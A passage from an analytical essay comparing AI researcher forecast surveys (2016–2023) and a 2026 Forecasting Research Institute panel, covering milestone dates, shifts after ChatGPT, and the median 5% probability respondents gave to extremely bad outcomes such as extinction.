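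The published dates look worst in mathematics. The aggregate forecast was that a machine could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, in 2050. According to Planned Obsolescence, several AI systems got perfect scores at the July 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The two contests differ, but both use hard problems with known solutions. Systems that can solve such problems and also settle open research questions should be able to match the best Putnam entrants, which would put the milestone at least 24 years ahead of the forecast.

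The aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do mathematical research within 43.4 years, by about 2059. The survey defined this as "routinely and autonomously" proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, including coming up with the theorems.

By August 2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months, often enough to count as routine, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. In January the forecaster at Planned Obsolescence had given only about a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top journal or conference by the end of the year, and by August considered that prediction "beaten in spirit". Several people objected that AI agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. That objection matters less for the survey's milestone, which requires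 publishable theorems and does not mention writing them up.

The main obstacle to declaring the milestone met is that the machine must also think of the theorems. Answering a dozen open questions does not show that it can come up with theorems worth proving, because people had already posed those questions. But the survey asked only whether a leading lab could get a machine to do this work within a year. If one could, the milestone has been met 33 years before the published date. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of its being met this early.

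## The repeat surveys and the 5% extinction figure

Most of the dates forecast in 2016, including the one for HLMI 45 years out, are still too far off to check against events. But surveyors have since asked similar researchers the same questions, which provides a partial test. If a forecast date reflects real knowledge, it should stay roughly the same until news gives people a reason to change it.

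The first follow-up is of little use for measuring changes in opinion. Baobao Zhang, who co-wrote the 2016 survey, led it in 2019. It surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of 2,652 took part. Zhang's team changed the definitions, so a different forecast date could reflect a change in opinion or only the new definitions.

AI Impacts repeated the survey with almost identical questions in mid-2022 and October 2023. Grace and colleagues reported both rounds together in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The dates below are the years in which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

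| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2025 paper gives 2136 as the 2016 date for full automation, probably because the 2017 abstract had rounded 122 years to 120.)

The headline date for HLMI hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier between two surveys about 14 months apart. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The 2023 survey also included authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two held very similar views to the whole sample, so adding venues did not cause the shift.

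Researchers seem to expect HLMI sooner with each survey if you compare the years by which they gave it a 50% chance, but not if you compare the years for a 10% chance. The 10% year was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey.

The forecasts for full automation are harder to explain. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for a 50% chance of full automation moved 26 years later, while the date for HLMI moved one year earlier. Part of the reason may be that a change in who answers can easily move the 50% point of an averaged curve. The date for a 10% chance moved only one year, from 2036 in the first survey to 2037 in the third.

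The gap between the two questions was therefore not a chance result of the 2016 sample, but the repeat surveys do not explain it because they kept the original question order. The other wording effect also appeared again. In 2023, the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away with the fixed-years wording and 17 years away with the fixed-probabilities wording.

The 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to do everything 14 years sooner than the 2016 panel had, but most of the nearer dates in the 2016 abstract moved later. The dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon were all later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 of the narrow tasks with 2016 and found that 15 had moved later.

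Those views could fit together if respondents had become more confident that automating AI research would quickly lead to automating everything else. AI researcher was the one occupation whose forecast moved earlier, and if machines take over AI research soon, they might then quickly master all other work. But respondents' answers about such rapid progress hardly changed. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

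AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. When AlexChalk asked a forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied that the results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still listed the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, and the AI Impacts blog listed none as of May 2026.

### Forecasting the past

The 2022 questionnaire repeated all 32 milestones, some of which machines had already reached. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion. The median respondent in 2022 predicted that a machine would play well enough to win that tournament in 2027. Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none that arrived later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so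 early.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the poker question as asking for something harder. Alexander responds by citing five milestones that ChatGPT reached a few months after the survey closed. That explanation doesn't apply to these milestones, because no machine had reached them when the panel predicted they were four to ten years away.

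Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out view name a number of years that sounds reasonable. They might say six years for anything that seems "hard, but not impossible", whatever year they are asked. For something that happens in 2023, that answer looks prescient if given in 2016 but foolish if given in 2022. If he is right, the 2016 panel's good record on milestones was partly luck.

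If respondents always said a milestone was the same number of years away, every predicted date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median shift was three years, so Alexander places the experts about halfway between forecasting a fixed year and repeating a fixed number of years. Respondents evidently like round numbers, but the most common median also fell, from ten years in 2016 to five years in Alexander's table for 2022, where it appears for 16 of the 32 milestones.

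The explanation fits the HLMI forecasts less well. If respondents had kept placing HLMI 45 years away, the 2022 survey would have given 2067 and the 2023 survey 2068, but the actual forecasts were 2060 and 2047. ChatGPT may well have changed which distances sound reasonable, but that would be hard to tell apart from experts changing their minds because of evidence.

Ignorance could also account for some of the errors, since a computer vision specialist who was asked about poker might never have heard of Pluribus. The 2022 panel also predicted the order of milestones poorly. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the panel expected and the order in which the milestones were reached. The 2023 panel may not have done much better. It expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it produced publishable mathematical theorems, but by late 2026 AI was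 much further along with the theorems.

### One in twenty

The 2016 survey also asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst.

The 2017 abstract did not mention the 5% figure, so reporters who used it had read further. Most of them found it comforting, and AI Impacts noted in its list of coverage that outlets usually described it as low. The Daily Mail and the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma treated it as good news, and New Scientist found it less alarming than the prospect of social upheaval, but Axios emphasised the risks.

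Grace thought it "worthy of special note" that scientists gave a project they knew well a 5% chance of ending about as badly as human extinction. She added that the figure might turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities or something". The newspapers were right that the typical respondent thought catastrophe unlikely. But whether 5% is low depends on the outcome, and few people would consider a 5% chance of a bridge collapsing low.

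"Extremely bad" is vague, and extinction was only the example. In 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts therefore also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent got one of two versions in 2022 and one of three in 2023. Grace and colleagues give these results for 2023, with the original question in the top row:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
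|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI turning out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The medians look steady, but two of them are inconsistent with each other. Human extinction or disempowerment through losing control of AI is one form of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. The 2022 round had the same reversal. As with the questions about tasks and jobs, different people answered each version. Perhaps the median is higher for loss of control because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

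Respondents were far from agreeing on 5%. In 2023, about four in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and one in ten put it at 25% or more. Zhang's 2019 survey offered the same five outcomes, and the median probability for the worst was 2%.

Grace's doubt about small probabilities gained some support in 2023, when Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'.

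AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is a good answer to the claim that people rounded up, but a weaker one to the possibility that many had no number in mind and typed 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. It argues convincingly from this that an influx of worried researchers did not produce the figure. But 5% may be a stock answer if people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else. The surveys do support AI Impacts' more modest conclusion that ordinary AI researchers do not dismiss the danger.

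### From reassurance to alarm

According to the abstract of the January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes "as bad as human extinction". This gave reporters a more alarming way to present the answers than a median of 5%, although, according to the same abstract, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts has since conceded that shortening such results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

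Some coverage still presented varied answers as unanimous. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that researchers' opinions vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize this research more.

By 2026, much vaguer odds than the survey's could make alarming news. That September, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported in Axios that AI researchers "shook the world" by acknowledging a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Ten years earlier, the median survey respondent had given a 5% chance to a comparable outcome, though with no deadline, and newspapers had called it good news. Scribner did warn that no scientific method can establish the odds, and quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had put them at 10% to 20%, calling such numbers a "gut feeling".

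AI researchers may have become more worried. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster progress. These were separate surveys, so the difference between them does not measure whether researchers changed their minds.

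### The forecasts of 2026

The most recent expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have strong records of prediction. In April and May it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, the same year as the 2023 forecast for HLMI.

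The match is a coincidence, because the questions differ. HLMI covers every task and must be cheaper than human workers. The institute's AGI only has to do non-physical work, and only 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, and it can cost up to five times as much as a human worker. In other respects AGI is the harder target, because it must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile and be on sale, while HLMI only has to be feasible.

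The 2050 date also depends on a condition. Panelists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, for which the median was 80%, and then said when they expected it if it did. For the experts, the second answer reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. A date comparable with the HLMI dates has to include the chance that AGI does not come this century:

P(AGI by year t) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year t, if it comes before 2100)

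This reaches 50% when the last term is 62.5%. If the last term rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the odds are even in about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but it puts the experts' date much closer to the earlier date of 2061 than to 2047.

The panelists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when AGI would arrive. Someone could be sure that AI will meet the definition in 2045 and still expect colleagues to argue about it until 2055. After the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* launched the panel, critics objected that the institute had presented a forecast of panelists' votes as a plain probability, and the institute changed the wording.

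The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3 hours 24 minutes, succeeding four times out of five. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains the condition on its AGI date in the text of its June report, but the heading above that text omits the condition and gives only "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That is about seven years earlier than the experts' answers imply once the condition is taken into account.
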